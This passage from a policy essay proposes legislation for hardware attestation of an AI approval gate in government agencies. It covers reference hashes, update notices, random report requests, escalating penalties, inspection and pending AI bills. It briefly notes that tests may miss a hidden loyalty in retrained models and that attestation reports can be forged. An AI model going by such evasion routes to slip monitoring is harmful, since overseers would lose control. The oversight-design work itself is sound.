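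The simplest clause, which would print the gate's hash in the law and forbid the agency to run anything else, would fail at the first security patch. A patch changes the hash, so the agency would have to break the law or keep running software with a known vulnerability until Congress amended the law. The toy register described earlier had six measured items, from the firmware to the program that runs the model. If the agency updated each of them four times a year, Congress would have to pass 24 laws a year for one server. In practice the agency would patch anyway, and everyone would get used to ignoring mismatches.

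The law should instead fix the rule (any three of five named officials) and leave the hashes to a register that reviewers keep up to date. It also has to define what the machine measures:

> The report shall cover every file that affects which commands need approval, who may approve them, how many approvals they need, or how the model carries them out.

The broader wording would still cover the officials' card details if the agency moved them to a database during an upgrade, perhaps for good reasons. A law that named only "the gate program and its settings file" would be easier to read, but after such a move both files would still match, and nobody outside the agency would know whose cards the gate accepted. Because the broader wording is vaguer, the approval should list the files it covers on the first day, and reviewers should confirm that changing each one changes the report.

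The next clause decides who fixes the reference values:

> No reference value takes effect until the agency and the outside office named in the approval have both signed it and entered it in the release log.

This is the joint signing described earlier, and the same constitutional limits apply to the choice of outside office.

### Notice of updates

O'Keefe suggests that Congress expressly allow some changes, such as better cybersecurity, and prohibit others, such as adapting the software to riskier uses. A new hash shows that a file has changed but not how, so reviewers have to read each change to tell which kind it is.

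The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill about private AI companies, offers a drafting model. Its July text defines a "substantial modification" broadly, as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment. It leaves the exact criteria to regulations due within 180 days, which is sensible for technology that changes quickly. But the official who writes the regulations would be an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress copied this arrangement for the gate, the executive would decide which changes to its own system mattered. Congress should therefore write the most important categories of change into the law.

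| Change | Example | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A kernel patch | Give reviewers the source code and new hash five working days before installing it |
| Urgent repair | A hole that attackers are already using | Install the repair at once and send the same material within 24 hours |
| Officials | A new general counsel's card | Show proof of the appointment and get both signatures on the new settings |
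| Model | Retrained weights | Repeat the approval's safety tests and wait 30 days |
| Rule | A threshold of 2, or a shorter list of restricted commands | Obtain a new law |

FRONTIER would give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That would be too long to wait for a report of an urgent repair to the gate, because the repair could be malicious.

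New versions of the model are the hardest category. Requiring a law for each one would leave the agency with an outdated model for years. But tests can miss a hidden loyalty, so a review period offers much less protection here than it does for a kernel patch. Congress could stop a version during the 30-day review only by passing another law, which the president could veto. A sunset clause, which O'Keefe recommends for particularly risky systems, gives Congress more control. If the approval expires after a year, the agency has to return to Congress and defend all the changes it has made.

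The law must also specify what happens when reviewers miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a weakness of this kind in a proposed federal framework for AI companies. The framework requires a government evaluation before a model's release, but lets the developer release the model if the evaluators run out of time. The requirement therefore works only if the evaluators have enough staff and tools to finish. For the gate, a missed deadline could allow a maintenance patch, which reviewers can examine later, but it should never allow new settings. Otherwise the agency could put new settings into force by submitting more changes at once than reviewers can examine in time.

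### Who may ask for a report, and how often

> The inspector general, the chair and the senior minority member of each oversight committee, and any court hearing a case about the system may each request a report at any time.

The minority member is on the list because a majority loyal to the president might never ask. O'Keefe plans for the same problem in a proposed Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), which would have separate majority and minority staff as well as some shared nonpartisan staff.

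An agency would probably prefer quarterly reports. Suppose someone replaces the gate for one hour. If four requests a year arrive at random times, the chance that one of them falls within that hour is about 1 in 2,200. For frequent random requests, the chance of missing the replacement is

**e^(−requests per hour × hours)**

where *e* is about 2.718. One request an hour on average would miss a one-hour replacement 37 percent of the time, and six an hour would miss it 0.25 percent of the time. A request costs the server very little, so the law has no need for a low limit. The verifier can send the requests automatically, and on a classified network it can do so from inside. These requests would supplement the continuous reports described earlier.

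Forethought proposes that Congress designate logs of government AI use as federal records, which agencies may not destroy as they please. The designation should also cover attestation reports, especially reports of failed attestations.

### When a report fails or does not arrive

A law that punishes a "failure" has to define the word. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. For the gate, a law can define failure exactly, as an invalid signature, any measurement that differs from the reference value, firmware on the verifier's list of unsafe versions, or no report within two minutes.

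O'Keefe suggests that for particularly risky systems, Congress could void the whole approval if the agency breaches any required safeguard. That is too severe if a power cut has interrupted reporting, and an overseer might hesitate to declare a failure if one failed report would shut down a weapons system. But if the agency only had to write a letter after each failure, it would have little reason to fix the problem. The consequences should therefore grow the longer a failure lasts.

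| Time without a valid report | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The inspector general's verifier stops certifying the gate's key, so weapons and telephone companies that check it refuse new restricted commands |
| 1 hour | Both parties' members on the oversight committees receive automatic notice |
| 24 hours | The agency's director signs an explanation under penalty of perjury |
| 7 days | Authority to use the system for restricted commands ends until a court finds that the approved gate is back |

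Routine commands continue throughout. An agency could still cheat during short gaps in attestation, so the law should count their total length. A server that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The law could treat a monthly total above that as a failure, and it could require a physical inspection after any single gap of 15 minutes or more, which is long enough to steal a processor's key.

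The verifier at the first step works for the inspector general because a legislative office that switched off an executive system would face a constitutional objection under *Bowsher v. Synar*. For the last step, Congress could adapt FRONTIER's procedure for emergency orders against dangerous models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a fast hearing at which the government must justify its order, followed by review in the federal courts in Washington, with a copy of every order sent to Congress. For the gate, the burden should be reversed. The agency has the server, so it should have to show that the server is in order.

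FRONTIER's fines, up to $10 million per violation per day, would not work well against an agency, because fining one only moves public money around. Penalties for individuals make more sense, and attestation would help prove the violations. O'Keefe's penalties apply to willful violations, and officials can usually say they were confused, as the NSA's did. A director who received an automatic notice at 3 p.m. and used the system for surveillance at 5 p.m. would have trouble making that claim.

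### Secrecy and inspection

> The following are unclassified: the number of approvals required, the offices that may give them, the hashes of approved software, and, after 30 days, whether each report passed.

Without such a list, the agency could classify the pass results along with everything else. The 30-day delay is there because an enemy could learn from a failed report that the system is down. The gate's other settings and the server's location can stay secret from the public, but the committees' cleared staff should see them.

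> Inspectors named in the approval may enter any room that holds the system, without notice, and may examine or copy its source code, settings and logs.

CAIRO would have cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. Congress could also use the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency. A House draft bill would have the GAO audit the security of AI model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. But the executive branch grants security clearances, so the law should set a deadline for clearance decisions and let a court hear complaints about delay.

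The Netherlands already gives an outside body this kind of access. Its Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) has a legal right to inspect the computer systems of the country's two intelligence agencies directly, without requesting particular documents. Since July 2024 it can also order the agencies to stop some cyber operations, and the responsible minister can appeal to a high administrative court. Direct access does not prove that the software inspectors see is the software reviewers approved, so attestation would still be useful. But the Dutch arrangement weakens the argument that secret agencies cannot function with outsiders in their systems.

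### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, all aimed mainly at the companies that develop it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Bill | Main check | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
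| MONITOR | Government approval before a model's release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI | Government safety standards and tests before internal or outside use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Each proposal would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison includes no duty to verify the government's own deployments. The July text of FRONTIER excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would not have to count possible harm from an agency's lawful use of a model.

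The sponsors' argument for outside checks also applies to agencies. Representative Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The White House's AI task force also gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

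None of the three is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original FRONTIER bill has been in committee since July 23. The sponsors of SAFE AI released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

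The U.S. Senate bill *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment*, from the previous Congress, covered how federal agencies buy, develop and use AI, but it did not become law. A June 2026 House draft called for accountability in government AI adoption, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

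Senator Gillibrand's military AI bill, described earlier, is probably the best place for an attestation clause. An amendment could add the reference values to the notice the bill already requires, and could also create the right to request reports. Forethought points out that Congress must pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a separate law.

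### Defense contracts and security approvals

Contracts between AI companies and the Defense Department could also provide for checks. So far the companies and the department have mostly argued over permitted uses. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. O'Keefe's open questions include what "any lawful use" terms in such contracts allow and who decides.

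OpenAI announced in February 2026 that, under its own agreement with the department, it would run the safeguards itself on cloud servers and involve employees with security clearances. This is better than leaving the safeguards entirely to the department, because someone outside government can see whether they are working. But OpenAI is a supplier that wants the contract renewed, and its cleared employees cannot freely tell Congress or a court what they see. The two parties can also amend the contract without a public vote. Congress could require every such contract to let overseers' verifiers request reports directly from the company's servers.

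Some people in the industry want the executive branch to use attestation in its own security approvals. Before a federal system can process classified information, a designated official has to authorize it, usually based on documents and periodic audits. Anand Kashyap argued in Federal News Network in August 2026 that a continuous, hardware-signed record of what was running would be "a much stronger basis for an authorization decision". Kashyap is chief executive and co-founder of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software and would profit if agencies took his advice.

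The argument is sound for the threat Kashyap has in mind, an administrator or a thief with an administrator's password. A TEE can stop someone who is able to log in at the console, whereas cutting a network off from the internet does not. But Kashyap's claim that software cannot forge the reports is too strong, as Shen and Qin's attack on AMD processors showed. Although the reports would go to a security officer inside the executive branch, Congress could later ask for the same reports at little extra cost if agencies buy the equipment for this purpose.

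### Whether Congress could make it work

Many legislators know little about AI. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, admits to being "far from an expert" after four years of study, and doubts that everyone in Congress has made the effort. O'Keefe calls this lack of knowledge perhaps the most compelling objection to the proposal, but answers that unsupervised automation of the executive would be worse. Early Congresses settled details as small as soldiers' daily rations, and CAIRO would supply the technical knowledge. Attestation makes legislators' task somewhat easier because it separates the political question from the technical one. They can decide whether three officials are enough without understanding a hash. But they need staff who understand hashes, and a CAIRO with four employees would approve submissions without properly checking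 them.

The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. The Justice Department, which is part of the executive, would prosecute violations. O'Keefe compares the penalties to those of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. That comparison is discouraging, because nobody is known to have been convicted under that act. Safeguards that don't depend on a prosecutor are better, such as keys that stop working after a failed report and a right for people like the journalist to sue. Vendors are easier to deter than officials, since a later administration could prosecute a company that helped this one.

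A run of passing reports could also make a committee complacent. Its members may take "the gate passed" to mean "the agency is obeying the law", although the reports don't cover machines missing from the inventory. The law could require every summary to begin with what the reports do not cover. A yearly drill would probably do more good. Inspectors would install a one-approval gate on a spare server without warning the verifier's staff, then measure how long the alarm took to reach the committee. If it never arrived, the committee would have reason to re-examine the year's passing reports.

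Agencies will object that outside checks slow urgent operations. The statute already requires waiting for three officials, and the check adds almost nothing to that wait. The main danger is a false alarm that locks the system during an attack. Forethought takes the general worry about delay seriously and prefers safeguards that do not significantly slow the adoption of AI.

An emergency exception could let three of the five officials authorize a single command on paper while the reports are failing, with a copy due to the committees by the next morning. A human technician could then carry out a wiretap order without the AI system. That will not work for a drone swarm that only the model can direct, so the agency would need a second attested server, ready to take over when the first one fails.
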